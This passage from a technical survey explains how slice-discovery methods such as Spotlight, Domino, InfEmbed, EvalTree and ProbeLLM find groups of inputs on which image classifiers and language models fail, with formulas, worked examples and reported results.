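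The program starts with a spotlight over the whole data set and gradually narrows it, with a penalty that grows as the total weight approaches the minimum. To find another weak region, it reduces each input's loss according to its weight in the first spotlight, then searches again. In the example with a precision of 1, the losses at 8 and 9 become zero, so the next spotlight must center among the other three points.

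For a model that predicted gender from photographs of faces, the first five spotlights mostly contained faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly covered, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. GEORGE's worst clusters on the same model each had a single label but mixed camera angles, lighting and obstructions. For a model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish. The model, trained only on English, consistently classified them as negative.

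Sorting the reviews by loss wouldn't have revealed this, because almost all the reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled. One, for example, was a complaint about a CD labelled as a four- or five-star review. Mislabelled reviews are scattered among correctly labelled ones that resemble them, so a spotlight that covers a whole region is less likely to single them out. Spotlight's results on chest X-rays and on a question-answering data set were more ambiguous, as d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge.

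Spotlight's regions are always round because the weight depends only on distance from the centre. Yu and colleagues argue that similar inputs lie along a curved surface in the embedding space, so straight-line distance can be misleading. Their program, MCSD, links each input to its nearest neighbours and measures a slice's coherence by its "manifold compactness", the number of links inside the slice divided by the number of its members. If each point links only to its single nearest neighbour, the slice {8, 9} in the example has a compactness of 1, because the two points link to each other, and the slice {2, 8} has a compactness of 0.

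MCSD gives every input a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + λ Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σ *w*ᵢ ≤ α*n*

where *l* is the loss, *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if input *j* is one of the nearest neighbours of input *i* and 0 otherwise, λ sets the importance of coherence, and α is the largest share of the *n* inputs that the slice may contain. Adding inputs never lowers the total, so the program fills the whole allowance even if the weak group is smaller. The user therefore faces much the same problem of guessing the size as with Spotlight.

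One model recognised blond hair with 76.4% accuracy among blond people. MCSD found a slice where the model's accuracy was 33.8%, and the sample Yu and colleagues show from that slice contains only men. Domino, which fits a mixture model, found a slice with nearly the same accuracy, but only somewhat more than half of the people in its sample were men. A developer would have seen the problem more easily in MCSD's slice.

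MCSD uses only the losses, so it also works on models that detect objects. It found that a detector did worse on pedestrians at night, with an average precision (a standard score for detectors) of 53.8% against 71.4% overall. For traffic lights, MCSD also found a slice of night scenes, on which the detector scored 57.3%, but Spotlight found a slice on which it scored 46.3%. Yu and colleagues preferred MCSD's slice because it was more compact. Judging slices by compactness favours MCSD, which maximises it directly, but MCSD also did better than Spotlight and Domino on a benchmark with known slices.

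### Fitting the errors along with the images

Domino, from Eyuboglu and colleagues, extends the Gaussian mixture to include the labels and the target model's predictions. Each slice has a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. The program adjusts all three to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice *j*) × P(embedding *i* | slice *j*) × [P(label *i* | slice *j*) × P(prediction *i* | slice *j*)]^γ

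where *i* runs over the inputs and *j* over the slices. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count. At γ = 0 they drop out, and Domino becomes an ordinary Gaussian mixture. At a very high γ, images with the same label and the same prediction end up together even if they look nothing alike.

Suppose a model classifies an X-ray as healthy, but the patient has a collapsed lung. The X-ray could belong to either of two equally large slices, A and B. The model classifies most of the X-rays in both slices as healthy, but 10% of those in A show a collapsed lung and 90% of those in B do. The X-ray's embedding is 100 times more likely under A than under B, so at γ = 0, where Domino considers only the embedding, it puts the X-ray in A with a probability of 0.99. Each increase of 1 in γ multiplies the odds in favour of B by nine. The probability of A falls to 0.92 at γ = 1 and 0.55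 at γ = 2, and by γ = 10 the X-ray is almost certainly in B, with the other missed cases.

The formula doesn't directly measure whether labels and predictions agree. If half the labels in a slice are positive and half the predictions are positive, the model could be right about every image or wrong about every one. But slices with a single label and a single prediction fit the data better, so Domino tends to produce groups such as false alarms that look alike.

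Domino also attaches a phrase to each slice. It uses CLIP, which places text and images in the same space, to embed thousands of candidate phrases. It then takes the average embedding of the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase closest to the result. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, one for "car" and one for "snow". A slice of cars in snow averages (0.9, 0.6), while all cars average (0.9, 0.1). Without the subtraction, the phrase "car", at (1, 0), scores 0.9 and "snow", at (0, 1), scores 0.6, so Domino would pick "car". The subtraction leaves (0, 0.5), so "car" scores 0 and Domino picks "snow", which scores 0.5.

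On everyday photographs with known slices, Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the errors, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. Domino can only choose from the list of phrases it is given, so if the right phrase is missing, the slice gets a wrong or vague name.

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino for chest X-rays by adding the radiologist's report and the image file's metadata to the embedding. They trained classifiers with deliberate weaknesses and set γ to 10. When a misleading correlation with medical devices caused the errors, precision-at-10 was 0.57 with images alone and 0.64 with images and metadata. When the classifiers were weak on X-rays taken from the side, metadata alone scored 0.91, but the metadata included the viewing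 angle, which defined the weakness.

Slices were harder to find when labels were noisy. Using images alone gave a score of 0.67, no better than the share of all misclassified images that had the relevant attribute. With metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. The mixture had few relevant images to fit because the weak group made up only a fifth of a 300-image test set, and the label noise also caused errors outside that group.

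To describe the slices, Liu and colleagues looked for words that appeared more often in the reports and metadata of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. For the device problem, the program returned words such as "tube" and "line". For the noisy labels, which affected X-rays taken from the front, it returned "portable", which in this data indicates a frontal X-ray. A developer who didn't know that might have dismissed a correct clue as irrelevant.

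*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which reduces the data much further. It takes the target model's features for all images of one class and reduces them to two dimensions with scvis, a program designed to identify cell types. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues chose scvis because biologists also look for small groups in high-dimensional data. PlaneSpot then adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, multiplied by a user-set weight, and fits a Gaussian mixture to the result. It chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each additional cluster.

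PlaneSpot then ranks the clusters by

importance = error rate × number of errors

If a cluster's score is its error rate multiplied by its number of errors, a cluster of 40 images with 30 errors scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5. A cluster of 400 images with 80 errors scores 0.2 × 80 = 16, and a cluster of five images with five errors scores 5. Ranking by error rate alone would put the cluster of five first, and ranking by number of errors would put the cluster of 400 first. The score favours clusters where errors are both frequent and numerous, which suits a developer with time to inspect only a few, but it could rank a rare and dangerous failure too low to be inspected.

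People can look at a two-dimensional map, but groups that are separate in the full embedding can overlap on it. PlaneSpot also handles one class at a time, so it splits up any weakness that affects several classes, such as trouble with dark images. Spotlight can find such a weakness in one search. On a model with 1,000 classes, it returned groups of tools, green plants and dogs that the model had trouble telling apart.

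### Grouping errors by their cause

These methods assume that inputs that look alike, to a person or to a neural network, probably fail for the same reason. InfEmbed, from Wang and colleagues, starts from the reason. It groups test inputs whose predictions depended on the same training examples, using a formula for the influence of a training example *z*′ on a test example *z*:

influence(*z*′, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

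The gradient ∇*L* lists how much the loss on an example changes with each of the model's parameters, and the matrix *H* describes how the gradients change. The result estimates how much the loss on *z* would rise if the developer removed *z*′ and retrained the model. A negative value means that training on *z*′ raised the loss on *z*.

By this definition, two test inputs share a cause if every training example influenced them in about the same way. Comparing them directly would require a list of influences for each input, with one number per training example, possibly millions. Wang and colleagues instead compress the gradients into "influence embeddings" of 100 numbers, built so that the dot product of a training example's embedding and a test input's approximates the example's influence on that input. They show that inputs with similar embeddings have similar lists of influences, so they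 group the inputs by running k-means on the embeddings.

If only the model's last layer counts, the similarity of two inputs is

(*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′) × (*x*·*x*′)

where *x* is the input's features, *y* is its true label written as ones and zeros, and *p* is the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose the label is (1, 0) and the model predicts (0.1, 0.9), so *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9). For a similar mistake with a difference of (0.8, −0.8), the first factor is 1.44. For the opposite mistake, (−0.9, 0.9), it is −1.62, and for a confident correct answer, (0.05, −0.05), it is 0.09. InfEmbed therefore separates misses from false alarms even when the images look alike, and it doesn't need a setting like Domino's γ.

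InfEmbed-Rule, a variant, lets the user set a maximum accuracy and a minimum size for slices instead of choosing a number of clusters. It keeps splitting the data until it finds such slices or the pieces become too small. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,000 everyday photographs, on which the model's accuracy was 69%, and looked for slices of at least 25 images with at most 40% accuracy. It found 25 slices with 954 images in total.

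One slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. The four training images that most hurt the model's performance on it all showed a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. Without seeing those images, a person would probably have called the slice incoherent. In a test on news articles, the model had 3% accuracy on a slice of 139 items. Most were labelled "science and technology", and the model classified them as "business", but the articles were about topics such as Intel's profits, so the labels may have been wrong.

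Wang and colleagues also created errors with a known cause by putting an artificial mark on every training X-ray from one age group and on none of the test X-rays. InfEmbed-Rule found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the most harmful training images had the mark. But every training image from that age group had the mark, so the result can't show whether InfEmbed-Rule had detected the mark or just the age group. A person still has to work out which feature of the harmful images matters. The method also needs the training data and the model's parameters, so an outside tester who can only query the model can't use it.

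Konforti and colleagues' CB-SLICE, published in May 2026, uses the target model's design to trace errors to their causes. It works on concept-bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake in the background", and then compute their answer from those predictions alone. When such a model answers wrongly, it has either predicted a concept wrongly or drawn the wrong conclusion from the right concepts.

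CB-SLICE takes only the inputs that the model got wrong and first looks for the concepts most responsible. It sets each concept in turn to "absent" and "present" and measures how far the answer moves:

score = (1 − *c*) × D(answer if absent, original answer) + *c* × D(answer if present, original answer)

Here *c* is the probability the model gave the concept, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each class, the program averages the scores over the errors and keeps the concepts with the highest averages.

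This score can miss concepts that the model gets wrong with great confidence. If the model is almost certain that a concept is present, setting it to "present" changes almost nothing, and the other term has almost no weight, so the concept scores close to zero on that input even if the model is wrong. The concept can still make the list if the model is less certain on other inputs, and Konforti and colleagues found that filtering the concepts this way substantially improved the results.

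Next, CB-SLICE fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's predictions for the selected concepts. Two extra terms favour slices whose members share both true and predicted concepts, so that each slice contains one kind of mistake. To explain a slice, the program switches each concept again and reports those that most change an input's probability of belonging to the slice.

CB-SLICE ranks slices by whether their members received the same wrong answer and how close together their concept predictions are, with a penalty for very small slices. It can't rank them by error rate because every input in a slice is an error, so the rate is the same for all slices.

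Konforti and colleagues tested it on four data sets with known error slices. In the table, the first number is precision-at-10, and the second is the share of all examples in the matching slice that belonged to the true slice. All the methods ran on concept-bottleneck models whose two stages were trained one after the other.

| Data set | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
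| Birds on land or water | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 |

Domino's result on the birds shows why the second number matters. Seven of its ten top-ranked images belonged to the true slice, but only about a sixth of all the images it grouped together did, so a developer who scrolled further would have seen mostly unrelated images.

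CB-SLICE had two advantages in this test. First, it discarded the correctly classified images before clustering, which Konforti and colleagues consider a likely reason for its lead. A preliminary run by Liu and colleagues suggests that other methods could gain from the same step, since clustering only the errors more than doubled precision for almost every type of embedding. Second, the concept lists included the attributes that defined the known slices, such as the background behind the birds. A real developer's list may lack the crucial concept.

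CB-SLICE's explanations are more specific than Domino's phrases. In one slice of land birds mistaken for water birds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so size was a strong but misleading cue. The background couldn't fully explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water. In the task of adding two digits, CB-SLICE found that the model kept reading a 3 on the right as a 2, a weakness nobody had planned.

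In other slices, the model predicted all the important concepts correctly but still gave the wrong answer, usually because the combination of concepts was rare. In the celebrity data, about 1.5% of men were blond and did not have big noses, compared with about 22% of women. Collecting more pictures of the rare combination would be a sensible fix here, whereas for the misread digits it would make more sense to collect more varied examples of the digit 3.

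The main restriction is that most deployed models aren't concept-bottleneck models. A developer can build one on top of an existing network, but this requires concept labels and extra training, and the new model's errors may differ from the original's.

### Starting from sentences

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses embeddings to find weaknesses but doesn't cluster them. For one class at a time, it translates the target model's features into a space shared by images and text. It then averages them over the images the model got right and subtracts their average over the images it got wrong. The difference points towards whatever is more common in the successes.

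The program then searches a collection of captions or medical reports for the 100 or 200 sentences closest to that difference. For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes. The reports came from a different hospital collection than the X-rays, so a developer doesn't need a report for each image. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads the sentences and proposes attributes that the target model might rely on, along with several test sentences for each.

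Finally, LADDER collects the images that match an attribute's test sentences poorly, and reports them as an error slice if their error rate is at least ten percentage points above the class's. In the collapsed-lung example, it tests the X-rays that seem to lack tubes. All the experiments together cost about $28 in language-model fees, because the language model reads only text.

In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, LADDER recovered known slices more precisely than Domino, especially on medical images. It can also describe relations that a cluster may fail to capture. In an artificial data set where a yellow box was always to the left of a red box in one class, the language model inferred from the captions that the classifier depended on the boxes' positions.

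However, a single average difference can mix several weaknesses. If the model misses some collapsed lungs because the patient has no drain and others because the image is blurred, the difference points partly towards drains and partly towards sharpness, and most of the retrieved sentences are likely to describe the more common cause. LADDER also depends on somebody having written down the relevant detail. Radiologists seldom describe the faint pattern a scanner leaves in an image, though LADDER can also pass technical data from the image files to the language model.

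### Clusters that follow something else

An embedding records many properties of an input, and the strongest, often the subject of the picture, may have nothing to do with the errors. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the subject by subtracting each class's average embedding from the embedding of every image in that class, so that what remained for a photograph of a beagle in snow would mostly represent the snow. They then reduced the embeddings to ten dimensions with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves out scattered ones. A language model described each cluster from a collage of ten images.

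The subtraction worked on photographs of 93 dog breeds. The breeds' silhouette score fell from 0.64 to −0.13, so the images no longer grouped by breed. The nine clusters that emerged included dogs in snow, dogs on furniture and dogs at shows. But 469 of the 887 test images, or 53%, didn't belong to any cluster, so any weakness among them would have gone unnoticed.

The worst cluster had 71% accuracy, compared with 90% overall, and its description included blur and cluttered backgrounds. But it contained only 14 images, four of which were errors. At the overall error rate, 14 images would include at least four errors about 4% of the time by chance, so finding one such cluster among nine isn't very surprising.

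The same procedure was less useful on military vehicles. Alblas and colleagues used 289 images cut from three videos filmed in Ukraine, and the clusters largely matched the videos. One cluster of 57 images had 44% accuracy and came almost entirely from the video with the poorest picture quality. The weakness was real, but sorting the images by video would have revealed it without clustering. The automatic description also omitted the poor quality. When the researchers combined these images with two other collections, most of the 22 clusters contained images from only one collection. They suggest subtracting the average of each video instead of each class.

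Changing the clustering algorithm may not solve this problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a method that clusters heatmaps showing which parts of each image influenced the prediction. K-means, HDBSCAN and two other algorithms almost never produced usable groups, possibly because the true groups differed so much in size. Drawing the groups by hand on a two-dimensional plot was far more reliable, but it worked only when the plot showed the right pattern. In photographs of blond people, the researchers were looking for a difference between men and women, but the plot often grouped the faces by background colour.

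## Finding groups of failures in language models

To find error slices, a developer has to know which answers are wrong. Developers can check a classifier by comparing each prediction with a label, but free text is harder to check. A program can compare the final number in a maths answer with a reference, or run tests on code. For an open request such as a cover letter, developers often use another language model as a judge to choose between the target model's answer and a second model's. They can show the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, because it may favour whichever answer comes first. The result is a win rate, so any weakness it reveals is relative to the second model and may partly reflect the judge's preferences.

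Failures in free text are also harder to group. An embedding of a question mostly reflects its topic, so two questions about compound interest lie close together even if the model misread one and made an arithmetic error in the other. A chemistry question on which the model made the same arithmetic error lies far from both.

### Grouping questions by the skill they require

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, group questions by skill instead of topic. Their program, EvalTree, arranges a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) into a tree in four stages:

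1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires, leaving out the details of the question.
2. An embedding model turns the phrases into embeddings.
3. K-means splits the questions into two to ten clusters, using whichever number gives the best silhouette score, and then splits each cluster in the same way.
4. GPT-4o mini names the clusters from the bottom of the tree upwards, summarising the names of the smaller clusters inside each one.

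The method builds the tree without using the target model's errors, so a developer can reuse the tree for other models. On MATH, a set of maths problems, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that need trigonometry.

To pick out weaknesses, the user chooses an accuracy threshold τ, and EvalTree runs a binomial test on every cluster. If the model's true accuracy on a cluster of *n* questions were τ, the probability of *k* or fewer correct answers would be

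P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × τ^*i* × (1 − τ)^(*n* − *i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

A cluster counts as weak if this probability is below 5%. At τ = 0.4, a cluster of 200 questions is weak if the model gets 68 or fewer right (34%), but a cluster of 20 is weak only if it gets three or fewer right (15%). EvalTree accepts clusters as small as five questions, but a cluster of five cannot count as weak at τ = 0.4, because a model with 40% accuracy would get all five wrong 7.8% of the time.

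EvalTree starts at the top of the tree and reports a weak cluster only if every cluster of at least 20 questions directly inside it is also weak. Otherwise it moves down a level. Suppose the model answers 30 of 100 algebra questions correctly, with 24 of 40 on basic operations and 6 of 60 on abstract algebra. "Algebra" is weak at τ = 0.4, but "basic operations" isn't, so EvalTree doesn't report "algebra" and checks the parts of "abstract algebra" next.

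This makes the descriptions specific, but it means EvalTree can miss a weakness that is spread evenly. Suppose a cluster of 200 questions splits into ten clusters of 20, and the model gets five right in each. Its accuracy on the whole cluster is 25%, far below the threshold. But a model with 40% accuracy would get five or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so none of the ten smaller clusters counts as weak, and EvalTree doesn't report the large one either. At best, it will report some even smaller clusters further down the tree. EvalTree also doesn't correct for the number of tests it runs, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when they choose τ.

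### Planted weaknesses and targeted training

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. Their version of TextDiff shows GPT-4o 50 questions the target model got wrong and 50 it got right, and asks for 20 possible weaknesses. It then finds the questions that match each suggestion and keeps the suggestions with the lowest accuracy. QualEval has a language model list the skills in small batches of questions and merge the lists into 20 skills. It then assigns each question to two of these skills and reports the skills with the lowest accuracy.

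To compare the methods, the researchers wrote ten weaknesses for MATH and planted them in a simulated model that had no others. In one version, the model had a 70% chance of correctly answering a question that involved none of the weaknesses, 14% if it involved one, and 2.8% if it involved two. Each method returned ten weaknesses. In the table, precision is the share of a returned weakness's questions that involve a planted weakness, averaged over the returned weaknesses. Recall is the share of a planted weakness's questions that the returned weaknesses cover, averaged over the planted weaknesses.

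| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

TextDiff and QualEval missed very little, but their descriptions were too broad. One planted weakness was solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree returned almost the same description, while QualEval's description covered solving linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general. The test suits EvalTree because every planted weakness was a skill, and because GPT-4o mini both wrote EvalTree's skill phrases and decided which questions tested each skill. But TextDiff also had an advantage, since it selected its weaknesses using the same matching procedure that scored them. When the researchers ran all three methods on real models and checked the results on separate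 questions, the models scored lowest on the weaknesses EvalTree found. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much in language-model fees with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval.

The descriptions were also useful for training. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 practice questions, with answers, aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found. Training on them raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH from 48.7% to 52.4%, which was 2.5 times the gain from questions aimed at maths in general. The small coding model DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B improved from 29.2% to 36.9% on data-science problems. On both tests, questions aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found led to larger gains than questions based on TextDiff's or QualEval's findings. When the program instead built the tree by always splitting clusters in two, accuracy reached 52.9% on MATH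 but only 33.4% on the data-science problems.

A low score can also reflect the judges' preferences rather than a weakness in the model. Zeng and colleagues ran EvalTree on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. In a cluster about communication on sensitive subjects, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. About 20% of the requests in this cluster were toxic, compared with 5% on the whole site. When only one answer was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time. Models lost votes for refusing toxic requests, so a developer who changed GPT-4 to win those votes would have made it less safe.

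### Writing new questions around past failures

EvalTree can only reorganise existing questions. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, to write new ones, starting from benchmark questions. The target model answers each new question, and the program uses the results to choose where to search next.

ProbeLLM alternates between a broad search and a local one. In the broad search, called Macro, it clusters the existing questions, shows the question-writing model one example from each cluster, and asks it for a question on a different topic. In the local search, called Micro, it makes small changes to an existing question, such as swapping a name or a quantity, to see whether the failure recurs.

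In both searches, the program keeps the questions in a tree and chooses which one to build on by a score:

score = failures / visits + β × √(ln(parent's visits) / visits)

Here "visits" is the number of new questions the program has written from this question or its descendants, and "failures" is how many of those the target model got wrong. The first part of the score favours questions that have led to many failures, and the second favours questions the program has hardly explored. Suppose a parent has 20 visits and two questions below it. The first has led to six failures in ten visits, and the second has led to one failure in two visits. At β = 1, their scores are 1.15 and 1.72, so the program explores the second. At β = 0.1, the scores are 0.65 and 0.62, so it explores the first.

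The question-writing model can search the web and run Python code to work out a reference answer to each new question. GPT-5.2 then judges whether the target model's answer matches it. Five people checked a sample, judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and agreed with all of GPT-5.2's decisions that they reviewed. On the other 6.4% of questions, a correct answer from the target model would be marked as a failure. If a model fails on 29% of the questions, wrong reference answers could account for up to 22% of its failures.

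To group the failures by kind of mistake, ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer. It embeds this description together with the question and clusters the results with HDBSCAN, which leaves out scattered points. To describe each cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. Without the successes, the language model might describe a cluster as "multi-step arithmetic" when the target model fails only on multi-step arithmetic with 32-bit numbers.

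The clusters seem coherent. When the five annotators saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. But the embedding includes the question, so topic still affects the grouping. One GPT-5.2 cluster was about hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy, so a developer can see what the questions were about but not what went wrong.

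The researchers ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. Error rates ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on language-understanding questions to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems. Across the benchmarks, Llama got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 35% to 67% of the questions from two other automated methods. The failures ProbeLLM found also formed more clusters than failures on the original benchmarks: 19 instead of 4 for Llama, and 10 instead of 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But between 32% and 51% of the failures, depending on the model, didn't fit into any cluster.

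### Failure rates in a search

A 90% error rate in a search doesn't mean that the model gets 90% of ordinary questions wrong, because the program is designed to return to places where the model has failed. In the earlier example, the model made 500 errors on 10,000 items, an ordinary error rate of 5%, and 120 of those errors were in a weak group of 200 items. If a search asks 100 questions and takes 80 of them from the weak group, the expected result is 48 errors on those 80 and about one on the other 20, an error rate of 49%.

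Recovering the ordinary rate requires weighting each group's rate by its share of real use: 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 3.9% = 5%. ProbeLLM's questions have no such weights because nobody knows how often users ask similar ones.

Comparing models by these rates is risky too, because each model gets its own set of questions. The rate also depends on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2's average error rate was 32% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama is much weaker than Claude, so the difference may come partly from faulty questions or wrong reference answers. Huang and colleagues also found that models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures, and took this to mean that their weaknesses were more varied. But a clustering program tends to find more clusters when it has more failures to group.

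Training on these failures can still help fix a model's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of failures and correctly answered questions. Both models improved on other questions of the kind they had failed, and their performance on ordinary benchmark questions held steady. The gains levelled off after 150 to 200 examples.

### Agreeing on what went wrong

ProbeLLM's groups depend on a language model's explanation of each mistake, which is harder to check than the answer itself. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 mark maths answers from 12 models in 11 languages and sort the wrong ones into categories. One category, "compositional collapse", covered answers where the model identifies an important detail and then drops or misuses it.

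Native speakers reviewed 179 of the answers. Beesetty compared their judgements with Claude's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.93 for whether an answer was correct, but only 0.09 for whether a wrong answer showed compositional collapse. The reviewers and Claude agreed about collapse 50.7% of the time, when chance alone would give 45.7%.

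The category was usable, since a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.66. The problem was mostly the instructions, because Claude's agreement with the second group rose to 0.64 when it received the same definition, example and yes-or-no question as the reviewers. The test used only eight kinds of maths problem, but it suggests that a developer should have people check a sample of a judge's explanations before clustering them.

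Even a reliable judge may have to choose between several correct descriptions of a failure. Half of the failures showed signs of more than one category, and a program took Claude's results and assigned each failure to the first category that fit. Compositional collapse accounted for between 26% and 76% of the failures, depending on the order in which the program checked the categories.

Beesetty also found a fault in the questions while following up the disagreements. One problem asked what percentage of some dogs' puppies had spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out that 702 of the puppies were spotted. The correct answer to the translated question was 11%, but the reference answer was still 89%. On two versions of this problem, Claude reported compositional collapse in 27 of the 32 answers marked wrong, though many of the models had correctly solved the problem they were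 given.

### Recovering patterns that are known to exist

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic methods could describe known weaknesses in real models. They used two sets of labelled questions. The first was the maths and health subjects from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The second was MathCAMPS, which has 4,900 school maths problems, each matched to one of 49 curriculum standards.

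They counted a subject or standard as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. They also measured each pattern's coverage, the share of all the model's errors that it contained. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such pattern, with 11% of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, with 38%. In MMLU maths, all five subjects qualified for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the patterns covered every error in the set. This shows that the model was bad at maths, but not which areas of maths it was worst at.

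The researchers tried four methods:

- Direct gives GPT-4o all the questions that the target model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- D5 asks GPT-4o how the wrongly answered questions differ from the correctly answered ones.
- IntegrAI clusters embeddings of the questions, has a language model describe each cluster, and refines the description using similar questions from outside the cluster.
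- Mapper Graphs builds a network of overlapping clusters of embeddings, merges neighbouring clusters with many errors, and has GPT-4o describe the result.

Another model, o3-mini, rated how closely each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). A method's score was its highest rating for each pattern, averaged over the patterns. A person who rated the Direct method's descriptions differed from o3-mini by only 0.05 points on average.

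| Questions and target model | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | not run |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
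| MMLU maths, GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct, the simplest method, often scored close to 4. Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions with a score of 4 were usually detailed enough to be useful. Descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. IntegrAI's highest score was 3.25, which it reached only when given the target model's written reasoning as well as the questions. Adding the reasoning had mixed effects overall, and it lowered Direct's score for Claude 3 Opus from 3.92 to 3.00.

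The table only partly supports Stringham and colleagues' conclusion that prompting worked better than clustering embeddings. Mapper Graphs also clusters embeddings and had the highest score, while D5 relies on prompting and did about as badly as IntegrAI. The particular method seems to matter more than whether it uses embeddings.

The scores also don't penalise false descriptions. A method that returned the right pattern along with 20 false ones would get full marks. All the known patterns were subjects or maths skills, which a language model can easily recognise from a list of questions. A weakness such as misreading double negatives, which could occur in any subject, would probably be harder to find.

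### Teaching people where a model fails

IntegrAI came from an earlier project by Mozannar and colleagues, who used IntegrAI's descriptions to teach people when not to rely on a model. The lessons didn't help people answer MMLU questions more accurately with GPT-3.5-turbo's assistance. Stringham and colleagues point out that accuracy may have been the wrong thing to measure, because a person can know that the model is likely to be wrong and still not know the answer.

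They repeated the study with 20 people but measured how well participants could predict the model's mistakes. Each participant said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, then studied the descriptions from the earlier project and answered again for the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations, *p* = 0.0009). Participants without a graduate-level background in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and the others by 11.

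The effect varied widely by subject. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. A vague slice hypothesis can therefore make people trust the model where it fails.

The study has other weaknesses. Everyone took the lesson and saw the same questions twice, so part of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had planned to hire crowdworkers, but in a second trial they trusted only two of six workers to have understood the task, so they recruited doctoral students in their field and the students' friends. These participants may have paid more attention than ordinary users would.

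### Failures in agent transcripts

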